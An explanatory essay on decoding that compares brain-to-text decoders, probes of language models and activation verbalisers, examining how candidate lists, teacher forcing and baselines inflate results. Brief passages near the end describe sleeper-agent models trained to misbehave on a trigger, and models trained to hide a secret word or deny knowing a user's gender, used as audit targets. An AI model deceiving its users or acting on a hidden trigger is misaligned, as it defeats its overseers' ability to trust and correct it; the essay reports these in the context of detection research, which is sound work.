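The team accurately describes this as decoding phrases absent from the training set, but the phrases were in the candidate list at test time, whereas a person's next remark would not be. By the formula in the second section, 44% accuracy with 1,594 candidates conveys about 3.7 bits per three-second segment if errors are evenly spread, roughly enough to pick one of 13 equally likely items. Three seconds of speech usually contain seven or eight words.

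The paper also shows what looks like a reconstruction of the sound. The team first trained a network to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much sound is present at each pitch over time. Whenever there was speech, a similar broad band of sound dominated the output. The final method's better spectrogram is an average of the 1,594 spectrograms on the list, each weighted by the probability the decoder gives its segment. Since the true segment is on the list, the average reproduces its spectrogram almost perfectly when the decoder confidently picks it.

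Many non-invasive studies still use closed lists. *MEGConformer* (2025) describes the standard tasks for LibriBrain, a large MEG dataset, as detecting whether speech is present, classifying *phonemes* (the sounds that make up words) and spotting keywords.

### When a language model writes the list

An fMRI decoder by Jerry Tang, Alex Huth and colleagues needs no prepared list. According to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023), it produces continuous text while a person listens to a story or silently imagines telling one.

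The decoder still chooses from candidates. At each step, a language model proposes several continuations of the text so far. An encoding model, fitted to many hours of that person's scans, then picks those that best match the scan, much as Kay and colleagues' models picked photographs. The list of photographs always contained the right one, but the language model generates its candidates without access to the true text, so the right wording may never be among them.

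The output therefore tends to capture the gist. Physics World's *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* gives the example of "I don't have my driver's license yet", which the decoder rendered as "she has not even started to learn to drive". The topic is right, but "I" has become "she" and the claim about not having started is new. Some of the agreement in a longer passage could come from the language model, since a model that has a few correct words can often continue the story plausibly. Running the decoder on a scan that doesn't match the passage would show how much of the agreement comes from the model.

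### Open text from implants

The best evidence for open text comes from electrodes in the speech motor cortex, which controls the muscles used in speaking. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with 256 of these electrodes who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that causes progressive paralysis. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which of 39 English phonemes he is attempting, if any. Language models then find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

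Each estimate is a choice from a short list of phonemes, but these can combine into any word in the vocabulary, much as Miyawaki and colleagues' patches combined into any grid. When the man repeated sentences he was shown, the system got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words per minute. When he moved his mouth without making a sound, accuracy was 96.5% at about 50 words per minute.

He also used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years and produced 183,060 sentences. He rated 53.3% of these as completely correct, corrected another 12.9%, and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. These are self-ratings, but only he knew what he had meant to say, and the researchers had told him to be strict.

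Home use was less accurate than the prompted test. The sentences averaged about 11 words, so 99% word accuracy would make about 90% of them perfect if word errors were independent. For most of this period the man used an earlier, less accurate decoder, but Card and colleagues also say that free conversation was not consistently as accurate as prompted speech. Output that contains errors can still be fluent. For example, he rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct.

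Researchers can check how much an implant depends on its language model. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier report on the same man, gives both the usual word error rate and the phoneme error rate before any language model is applied. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, on an implant for spelling out words, compares the system with a version that feeds random letter probabilities to the same language model, which shows how much the system can get right without brain data.

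Implants don't always work this well. *Acoustic Inspired Brain-to-Sentence Decoder for Logosyllabic Language* reports average character accuracies between 46% and 67% for a Mandarin decoder tested in four people in 2025.

### How teacher forcing gives away the answer

Several research groups have reported decoding open-vocabulary text from EEG, which requires no surgery. Many of their results relied on *teacher forcing*. A language model normally generates one word or part of a word at a time, based on the text it has generated so far. With teacher forcing, it is given the correct previous words instead of its own.

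Supplying the correct previous words at each step is a standard way to train a model, but in a test it gives away most of the answer. After "He was elected to the United States House of", a language model can add "Representatives" without brain data. If the model picks a wrong word, the correct one replaces it before the next step, so errors can't build up. Writing a sentence becomes a series of easy choices among a few likely words. In real use nobody could supply the correct words, because the device is meant to find them.

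Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, tested a well-known 2022 design in which a network translates EEG into latent features and a language model, BART, turns these into text. They used ZuCo, a public dataset of EEG from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. They trained the system on either EEG or random numbers, then tested each version on both. The table shows BLEU-1, which roughly measures the share of the output's words that also occur in the true sentence.

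| Trained on | Tested on | With teacher forcing | Without teacher forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.31% | 13.69% |
| EEG | Noise | 39.34% | 13.87% |
| Noise | EEG | 39.67% | 14.05% |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69% | 14.22% |

The system that never received any EEG did slightly better than the one trained and tested on it. Teacher forcing nearly tripled the scores and made both systems produce the same garbled version of a lukewarm film review. Without it, the EEG system's output for that review was "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946".

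Jo and colleagues found similar results with two other language models. Without teacher forcing, one of them, T5, scored 16.64% on EEG and 15.54% on noise. On another selection of the data, the gap was half a percentage point. The paper gives no margins of error, so these gaps may reflect chance or a very weak signal.

Teacher forcing can also inflate scores on an identification test. In *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether text from the same BART design was closer in meaning to the true sentence than to any of 23 distractors. With teacher forcing, it was closer 68.48% of the time. Without it, the model wrote the same sentence for every recording and scored 4.17%, exactly chance.

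*Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), a review, lists five more papers with similar methods that the problem may also affect.

### A new dataset with repeated sentences

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) repeated the noise comparison on ZuCo with eight models and found no statistically significant difference between EEG and noise. They attribute this partly to the dataset, because a person's EEG drifts with attention, fatigue and electrode position, and ZuCo does not have the same person reading a sentence in several sessions.

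They therefore recorded a new dataset, COFETT, in which two people silently recalled Chinese sentences, up to 16 times each. They trained models to predict a sentence's latent features rather than its text, and measured the correlation between the predicted and true features. The best model reached a correlation of 0.17 on EEG and 0.07 on noise.

This suggests that EEG carries some information about which sentence a person is recalling, but the signal is weak: a correlation of 0.17 explains only about 3% of the variation. When the team replaced the repeats with new sentences, the correlation on EEG fell to 0.07, the same as for noise. The method therefore seems to need repeated recordings of the same sentences, as Makin and colleagues' method did. Even with repeats, the text generated by the best model scored about the same on EEG as on noise, with a BLEU-1 of 16.2% and 16.0% respectively.

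The team also measured how similar pairs of recordings were. When the recordings came from the same person and were made close together in time, the similarity was 21.7% for the same sentence and 21.5% for different sentences. When they were made on different days, both figures were about 18%. The day of the recording therefore affected the signal far more than the sentence did.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues conclude that EEG-to-text is feasible. They estimate that, if the trend stayed linear, about 700 repetitions of each sentence would bring the match close to that between translations in two languages. That seems optimistic given the results, which come from two people chosen from seven volunteers for their ability to concentrate.

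### Why BLEU rewards fluent guesses

BLEU, a score developed for machine translation, counts words and short phrases that the output shares with a reference text. Suppose a person reads "The movie was a slow and clumsy drama". The output "The movie was a bright and funny comedy" shares five of its eight words with the original, so it has a BLEU-1 of 62.5% even though it reverses the opinion. "This awkward film dragged from start to finish" means much the same as the original but scores zero.

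A language model trained on film reviews and biographies learns which words are common in them. Even if the brain signal is useless, the model can still raise its score by producing common openings such as "The movie was" and "He was".

Wang and colleagues compared three systems without teacher forcing. They tested the earlier BART design, GLIM and their own system, SEMKEY. GLIM doesn't use teacher forcing in tests, but its output often starts with stock phrases. SEMKEY first estimates a sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG, then gives these estimates and the EEG features to a language model. Content words exclude common words such as "the" and "was".

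| System | BLEU-1 | Correct choice from 24 | Content words recovered from EEG | Content words recovered from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART design | 11.90% | 4.17% | 2.04% | 2.04% |
| GLIM | 7.84% | 10.74% | 1.24% | 0.56% |
| SEMKEY | 8.98% | 16.24% | 2.71% | 0.04% |

The system that writes the same sentence for every recording has the highest BLEU-1, but SEMKEY is clearly better at matching its output to the right sentence. SEMKEY's accuracy falls to chance on pure noise, so it depends on its input, unlike the earlier design.

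But SEMKEY recovers fewer than 3% of content words, barely more than the system with one fixed sentence. It estimates a sentence's topic as either film review or biography and its sentiment as one of two values, which makes four possible groups. If the groups were equally common, a decoder that knew only a sentence's group would score 16.7% on 24 candidates, and SEMKEY's score is close to that.

Even the topic might not come from the words. The film reviews and Wikipedia sentences in ZuCo belong to separate reading tasks, and EEG drifts over time, so a decoder might tell the tasks apart by differences unrelated to language. SEMKEY's encoder also receives labels for the person and the dataset, which could help it predict the topic. The noise test can't rule out either explanation.

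In one published example, the true sentence described Aldous Huxley as a British writer who emigrated to the United States, and gave his dates of birth and death. SEMKEY produced a biography of "Nicola Carvinsky", an American politician, actress, producer and writer, with different dates. It got the type of sentence and the word "writer" right, but the language model filled in the rest, including an invented person.

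*Brain-CLIPLM*, a 2026 system, has a more modest aim. It uses EEG to pick keywords from a fixed vocabulary, then has a language model write a sentence around them. *Brain-CLIPLM* reports that the EEG adds sentence-specific information beyond the language model's prior. It suggests treating EEG-to-text as recovering compressed meaning, since the signal is too poor for whole sentences. This design at least lets readers separate the words chosen using EEG from those the language model added.

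### Why a patient may want a strong prior

A language prior can make a device much more useful for someone who can't speak. Suppose a recording fits "bat" twice as well as "pat", but after "give the dog a" the language model gives "pat" 50 times the probability of "bat". By Bayes' theorem, the odds are 25 to 1 in favour of "pat", so the system writes "pat", and it will usually be right. If the person did mean "bat", a clearer recording that favoured "bat" by 1,000 to 1 would outweigh the prior.

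The Mandarin decoder was less accurate on phrases of two or three characters than on slightly longer ones, mainly because short phrases gave the language model too little context to distinguish words that sound the same.

A restricted system can also be useful. Makin and colleagues point out that a few hundred words would be quite useful to a patient who otherwise could not speak. The man in the study by Card and colleagues averaged 56 words per minute at home with his implant and its language models, compared with 6.3 when he typed with a head-controlled mouse.

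He could also check each sentence on a screen and correct it before moving on. In the sentences he corrected, he changed about one word in eight. A patient who can't respond reliably can't make these corrections, so if the language model writes a fluent sentence that the patient never intended, the family may have no way to tell.

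## What does a probe's accuracy say about a language model?

Researchers decode language models as well as brain recordings, to find out whether a model represents things such as grammar, the location of a city or the truth of a statement. They usually use a probe, and most probes select their answer from a short list.

### Training a probe

To build a part-of-speech probe, a researcher starts with sentences in which people have labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The researcher runs these sentences through a language model and saves each word's activations at one layer. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the language model, and measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

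The simplest probe is a linear classifier. A multilayer probe is a small neural network, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

The labels are the probe's candidate set. A common set of part-of-speech tags for English has 45 tags, and a probe that uses it can only return one of them. If the tags were equally common, a correct tag would convey 5.5 bits. A probe that sorts statements into true and false conveys at most one bit per statement.

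In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate probe may be detecting something correlated with the label, such as how common a word is. They add that the model may never use the information the probe detects.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, researchers often delete the direction the probe relies on from the model's activations and check whether the model gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that this doesn't remove the information, because a new probe trained on the altered activations was as accurate as the old one. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until linear probes did no better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, compared with under 3% when Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. This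 showed that the models used the information, which the probe's accuracy alone could not have shown.

### Testing a probe with random labels

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. It could recognise each word from the activations and memorise the word's usual tag, so the language model would contribute only the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and tried it on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

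In the control task, each distinct word in the vocabulary has a random tag, which it keeps in every sentence. The tags are drawn so that each is about as common as in the real data. A probe of the same kind then learns to predict these random tags from the same activations. Random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by recognising words and memorising their tags. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

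For example, "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run", but its random tag might be "adjective" in both. Suppose a test has 100 words, all of which appeared in training. Ninety always have the same real tag, and the other ten, like "run", have real tags that depend on the sentence. A probe that memorises each word's most common tag gets the 90 right and perhaps six of the ten, for 96%. It also gets all 100 random tags right, so its selectivity is −4 points. A probe that reads the tag from the activations but can't memorise words might score 97% on the real tags and 15% on the random ones, so its selectivity would be 82 points. If a paper reports only the accuracy on real tags, the two probes look almost identical.

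Hewitt and Liang's actual results for ELMo's first layer show a smaller version of this contrast.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe gained only 0.1 points over the linear one on the real tags, but it memorised far more. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. Cutting the multilayer probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely lowered its accuracy, so most of its capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

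Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to represent grammar better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which the probe can use as a shortcut.

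### What a selective probe can miss

Selectivity detects a probe that memorises. It does not detect a label set that is too small or too easy.

Suppose a probe sorts nouns into living and non-living things with 98% accuracy, and scores 52% on random labels. Its selectivity, the difference between these scores, is 46 points, close to the maximum of 50 for two equally common labels. If the noun could be any of 1,024 equally likely words, half of them names of living things, a correct answer still leaves 512 possibilities. The probe provides no evidence about whether the activations distinguish a giraffe from a dog.

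Jiang trained small networks on sequences of round and square brackets to output the depth, meaning how many brackets were still open. The sequences "([" and "[(" both have a depth of two, although a program that checks whether brackets match would have to store different information for each. Probes read the depth from these networks with 100% accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 24%, giving a selectivity of about 76 points.

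Jiang then probed depth-trained networks for the type of the innermost open bracket, using test positions where simple counts gave no clue. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the third of four layers, the probe was right 54% of the time in a transformer, the usual design for language models, and 50% in Mamba, an alternative design. In networks trained to report the bracket type, it was right 96% and 80% of the time, respectively. The depth probe was therefore accurate and highly selective in the depth-trained networks, even though their activations revealed almost nothing about which brackets were open.

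The contrast did not reappear in pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters, where probes could read the bracket type after either kind of training. In another test, small networks were trained only on a two-way grouping of four bracket types, yet a probe could still identify the exact type up to 59% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. So success with a coarse label doesn't show that finer detail is missing either, and researchers have to probe for that detail directly.

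In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed six models released between 2013 and 2019 for geographical knowledge. One probe judged whether two countries share a border. It was right 81% to 87% of the time, with a selectivity of 30 to 37 points. But other probes, which predicted latitude and longitude from the same models, were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average. The lower figure is about the distance from Paris to Moscow.

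A rough calculation suggests that a probe may be able to answer the border question well by detecting only which continent each country is on. Suppose there are five continents with equal numbers of countries, and neighbours are always on the same continent. Half the test pairs are neighbours and the rest are random. A probe that answers "yes" whenever two countries share a continent will be right about all the neighbours and four-fifths of the other pairs. Its overall accuracy will be 90%, higher than the tested probe achieved on any of the six models. Random labels can't expose this shortcut, because they are unrelated to both continents and borders.

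### Is memorising a problem at all?

Some researchers reject the question that control tasks are meant to answer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, call the choice between "the model encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. If a probe can predict the tags from the activations, they argue, the activations contain the information, however much work the probe had to do. The goal should then be to estimate the mutual information between the labels T and the activations R, which satisfies

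I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations. H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly its predicted probabilities fit the true labels. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, which brings the estimate closer to the true value. Researchers should therefore use the best probe they can build.

Pimentel and colleagues use a baseline that keeps the labels and changes the activations. Their *control function* replaces each word's activations with a fixed vector for that word, which discards the rest of the sentence. The difference between the information estimated from the activations and from the fixed vectors shows how much the context adds. They tested BERT, a 2018 model from Google, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than the control in only five. For the grammatical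 relation between two words, they gave a higher estimate in all eleven, but by at most 12%.

They conclude that part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative task for a probe, since most words have one likely tag. Hewitt and Liang's method would not have led to this criticism of the label set. With a control function, researchers can tell when a simpler input is enough to predict the labels, but not what the labels leave out.

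Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the best possible probe, but they also prove that a perfect probe would score equally well on any network that preserves its input, including one that has learned nothing about grammar. BERT's activations almost certainly differ for every sentence, so in principle they contain exactly as much information about the tags as the original text. Free-text descriptions of activations have the same limitation. Researchers can therefore learn something about the model from a probe only if they consider how easily it extracts the information, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that the field needs a better definition of ease of extraction.

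The two kinds of baseline may differ less than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) reports, from both theory and experiments, that controlling the labels is equivalent to controlling the activations as long as the control is random.

### When two controls disagree

Another common baseline is a network with the language model's design but random weights. If a probe does well on it, the probe itself must have learned much of the task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that the same probes can rank in opposite orders under this baseline and the control task.

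They train a *prefix*, a set of numbers placed before the text, instead of a separate probe. They add the word in question to the end of the sentence and train the prefix to make the language model output the right tag. The answer still comes from a list of 48 tags, each with its own special symbol. They compared this method with two ordinary probes on GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI.

| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) | Real tags, untrained network |
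|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

On the untrained network, prompting barely beat the 12.58% accuracy of always choosing the most common tag, so it seems to learn the least on its own. However, it has the worst selectivity of the three.

Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the assumption in control tasks that only the probe can contribute to learning random tags. When they repeated the control task on the untrained network, prompting's accuracy on random tags fell from 74% to 8%, and the other two probes also did worse. Accuracy on random tags therefore depends on both the activations and the probe, and low selectivity may partly result from the model making words easy to recognise.

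Testing on an untrained network may make prompting, Li and colleagues' own method, look less able to memorise than it is. Prompting uses a prefix to steer the model's layers, and random layers give the prefix little to steer. Prompting's low score on the untrained network could mean that the method needs a working network, not that it is unable to memorise. Li and colleagues raise a similar possibility.

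Comparing probe accuracy on trained and untrained networks can also make the trained one look worse than it is. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's basic word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as on ELMo's second layer. But selectivity was only 20.6 points on the untrained network, compared with 31.4 on the second layer. The probe probably relied more on word identity in the untrained network, so the similar accuracies don't show that the second layer learned nothing about parts of speech.

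Some recent work uses several baselines because each tests for something different. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares its probes with an untrained network, shuffled labels, random numbers in place of activations, and a probe that receives only the words in the prompt and their counts.

### Measuring how hard a label is to extract

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures effort directly, as the fewest bits a sender who has all the labels would need to transmit them to a receiver who has only the activations. The total includes any information needed to build the probe.

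In one version, the sender transmits the labels in growing blocks. The first 0.1% are sent without a probe, so each takes log2 K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Before each later block, the sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far, then use it to compress that block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log2 p bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90% and 1 bit at 50%. The message is shorter if the probe finds a simple rule early than if it memorises the label of each word, because memorised labels don't help compress the labels of new words.

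Voita and Titov tested a large multilayer probe on ELMo's first layer. It scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description length, or the number of bits needed to transmit the tags, was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. Description length also stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not, so researchers who measure it don't need to search for a probe of the right size.

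Description length, like selectivity, doesn't show whether the activations contain finer distinctions than the probe's labels. Labels for living and non-living things could have a very short description whether or not the activations also distinguish between species.

### Controls for position and trajectory

Barez and colleagues include control-task baselines in their standards for probing studies. Recent studies have adapted control tasks to shortcuts other than word identity.

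In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied the activations from one point in the reasoning into a separate run, where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. Their probes predicted this yes-or-no outcome from the copied activations. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting their position in the reasoning.

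Two controls measure how much of a probe's performance could come from recognising the position. One gives every position a fixed random label, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real outcomes among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between activations and outcomes. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real outcomes averaged 0.84 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.62 for the fixed random labels and 0.55 for the shuffled outcomes. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result.

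In Jiang's bracket task, depth changes by one at each step, so the labels for a sequence form a path. As a control, Jiang replaced each sequence's path with the whole path from another sequence, which kept the paths realistic but broke their link to the brackets. Control probes trained on these swapped labels scored about 24%, no better than a guess based on position alone. Neither position nor the typical shape of a path therefore explains the 100% accuracy of the probes trained on the real labels.

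A control task measures memorising only if the same items occur in both training and testing. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) tests whether a probe can read a model's answer (A, B, C or D) from its activations. Its control task gives each question a random letter. The probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control, exceeds 25 points at one position in the model's output and stays under 10 at another. But the test questions are not in the probe's training data, so memorising cannot help the probe predict their random letters. Any probe should therefore score close to 25% on the control, which makes selectivity roughly equal to accuracy minus chance.

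### Words and topics absent from training

Researchers can also prevent memorising by keeping some words out of training. A probe trained on "dog" and "table" and tested on "giraffe" has no memorised tag for "giraffe", so it can succeed only if the activations for nouns have something in common. When the data is split by sentence, as is usual, most test words also appear in training. If 95% of them do, a probe that memorises every training word will score at least 95% on the control task.

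Selectivity is misleading when probes are tested on words they weren't trained on. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes on Pythia, a family of open language models, to predict the frequency of words and short word sequences. No sequence appeared in both training and testing, so the control probes did worse than always predicting the average, which gave them negative scores. Subtracting those scores made the selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

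On two grammar tasks, the probe predicted random labels more accurately than real ones, so selectivity was negative throughout the model's training. The random labels depended only on the word, which is easy to read from the activations, while the real labels depended on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily as the model trained, so a negative value doesn't mean the information is absent.

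Splitting the data carefully doesn't remove every shortcut. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict if the next verb should be singular or plural, with no sentence opening shared between the training and test sets. A simple rule based only on the last word before the verb was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 66.9% for always choosing the more common answer.

Researchers can also hold out whole topics. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each probe on the 24 tasks it had not trained on, and the probes beat chance in 587 of the 600 pairings. But for Llama, average AUROC fell from 0.84 on the probe's own task to 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type, where the probes lost more than half of their advantage over guessing.

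A probe can also work almost perfectly on new cases without having found the concept it seems to detect. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, such as a particular year. The study built a detector from simple pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, without using examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour. The detector still identified the triggered state with an AUROC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this to a very large difference between triggered and normal activations, which many directions would detect. The detector would be useful as an alarm, but it can't be used to tell what the model is about to do.

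In the brain-decoding tests, the held-out category, such as skiing, was itself an answer the decoder had to produce. A held-out topic brings new questions, but the possible answers are still "true" and "false". Probes that output numbers allow a closer comparison. A researcher could train Liétard and colleagues' coordinate probe without any African cities and then test it on Nairobi. If the probe had only learned which familiar cities a name resembles, it would probably put Nairobi on another continent.

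## Do verbal descriptions of activations recover content?

An *activation verbaliser* is a language model trained or prompted to describe another model's activations in words. Unlike a probe, which can only return the labels a researcher gave it, a verbaliser can return any text, so it could report something nobody thought to look for. It has done so in a few audits of AI models. But researchers have often tested verbalisers on questions with few plausible answers, which a model could get right from the input text or general knowledge. The descriptions are also often wrong in their details, even when they can be used to pick out the right activation almost perfectly.

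### Questions that the input text already answers

In Patchscopes, a 2024 method by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, a researcher runs the *target model* on some text, copies the activations for the last token (a word or part of a word) and inserts them into a second prompt, such as "The name of the city is". The verbaliser, often another copy of the target model, then completes the sentence. It needs no training when the two models are the same. LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, instead trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. The researchers know the correct answers because they wrote the target model's instructions. For example, if they told it to talk like a pirate, they know how the verbaliser should describe its tone.

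*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on an earlier benchmark with six kinds of question, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The verbaliser can write anything, but few answers are realistic. For example, most famous athletes play one of a few popular sports.

Patchscopes also produces many guesses, because it inserts the activations at each layer of the verbaliser in turn. The usual scoring counts a success if any output contains the right answer. With ten equally likely sports and ten independent guesses, a method with no information would succeed 65% of the time. When Li and colleagues allowed only one output, by taking activations from one layer and inserting them at one layer, accuracy on sports fell from 73% to 16%.

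They also gave the same questions to a model that received the input text and no activations. In a third test, they trained one model to rebuild the input text from the activations and had another model answer from the rebuilt text. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Question | LatentQA, from activations | Input text only | Text rebuilt from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 82% | 82% |
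| Country a food comes from | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Position an athlete plays | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Company behind a product | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Constellation of a star | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| Average | 64% | 64% | 64% |

On average the activations added nothing, although LatentQA did better on the two athlete questions. On another model, Ministral 8B, the version given only the input text scored 68% and LatentQA scored 61%.

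The third column is an example of *text inversion*, in which a verbaliser recovers the input text from activations and answers from that text. This shows that the activations preserve the input, but not what else the target model represents. A researcher who has the input could simply read it.

### Answers from the verbaliser's own memory

A verbaliser is a language model, so it can answer questions from its own knowledge. To separate this from the target model's knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people, then asked verbalisers for each person's country, favourite food and four other facts.

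LatentQA named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotypes a name suggests, and 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. With invented names and facts, both LatentQA and Patchscopes scored zero on all six questions, although the target model had learned the facts.

The researchers then trained the verbaliser on invented facts too, with at most ten possible answers per question. LatentQA's average accuracy rose to 24%, but it was 27% when only the verbaliser had learned the facts. In that case the target model's activations can't have contained the facts, so the verbaliser must have recognised the person's name and supplied the rest from its own training.

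### Finding secrets with Activation Oracles

These failures came from verbalisers with fairly narrow training. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used a more varied training set of about a million examples. Some are questions about the target model's instructions, as in LatentQA. Others are yes/no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the verbaliser has to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations.

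One test of the oracles used the Taboo game, in which each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a different secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examines a model's internals. The oracle did not have the list of 20 words, but answering "moon" every time would score 5%, because "moon" was one of them. The earlier method therefore did no better than a fixed guess, but the oracle must have picked up something about the individual models.

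In another test, the oracle had to work out a user's gender, which the target model had learned to use but deny knowing. Only two answers were possible, so guessing would be right half the time. In a more open test, the oracle had to work out a hidden instruction that the target model was following. It succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of the same kind. In a fourth test, an auditing agent used the oracle to work out what kind of bad advice a model had learned to give. There were three kinds (financial, medical and sporting), and the oracle did as well as existing tools.

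Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles were the best method on three of the four tasks, although they had never trained on activations from models with secrets. The oracles could also recover biographical facts that a target model had learned but that were not in the input. Text inversion can't explain how an oracle can find a Taboo word that is absent from the text. More varied training therefore seems to overcome at least part of the problem that Li and colleagues found.

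### When the questions are open

In 2026, informal experiments on a larger model, Qwen3 32B, found Activation Oracles hard to use. About half of 77 answers were too vague to be informative. When the experimenters asked which number the model was about to give in an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even when the true answer was −8,369.

The main experiment concerned *backtracking*, where a model reasoning in writing stops, often with the word "Wait", and changes course. The experimenters asked the oracle why the model was about to backtrack. About 10% of the answers were correct and specific. After the experimenters removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300.

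The oracle did better when it had four plausible reasons to choose from. It picked the right one 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But a language model that saw only the few tokens at the turning point, such as "Wait", picked the right reason 47% of the time, so the options themselves must have made the answer much easier to guess. With only 15 questions, the difference between the two scores is about three correct answers. The result suggests that the activations carry some information about the reason, but the oracle often can't name a reason that it can pick from a list.

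Even correct open-ended answers are hard to interpret because an oracle may be recovering nearby words from the activations (text inversion), which more than half of its training examples reward. If the text just before the activations mentions modular arithmetic, an oracle can output that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic without detecting any uncertainty.

The experimenters tried to rule this out with two versions of each problem, one of which omitted a necessary fact. They found 54 short passages that could occur in the reasoning for both versions, such as "That means we only need to". The words were identical, so any sign of a missing fact had to come from the activations. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases.

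A second confound was that the oracle could answer from information in its own weights instead of the activations. Qwen models often withhold information about topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and the oracle could describe the withheld information. But the oracle was a modified Qwen model, and it sometimes gave more of this information with no activations than with real ones. Its training seems to have weakened its censorship.

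The oracle did have one clear success. When the experimenters slightly altered the model's activations to make it talk like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a language model could find any difference in the output.

### What AObench changes

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) set out to fix these problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They released AObench, 11 tests designed to make text inversion less useful. One test compares the oracle's answers on activations for identical tokens from different contexts to see whether they differ meaningfully. Others directly measure vagueness and invented detail.

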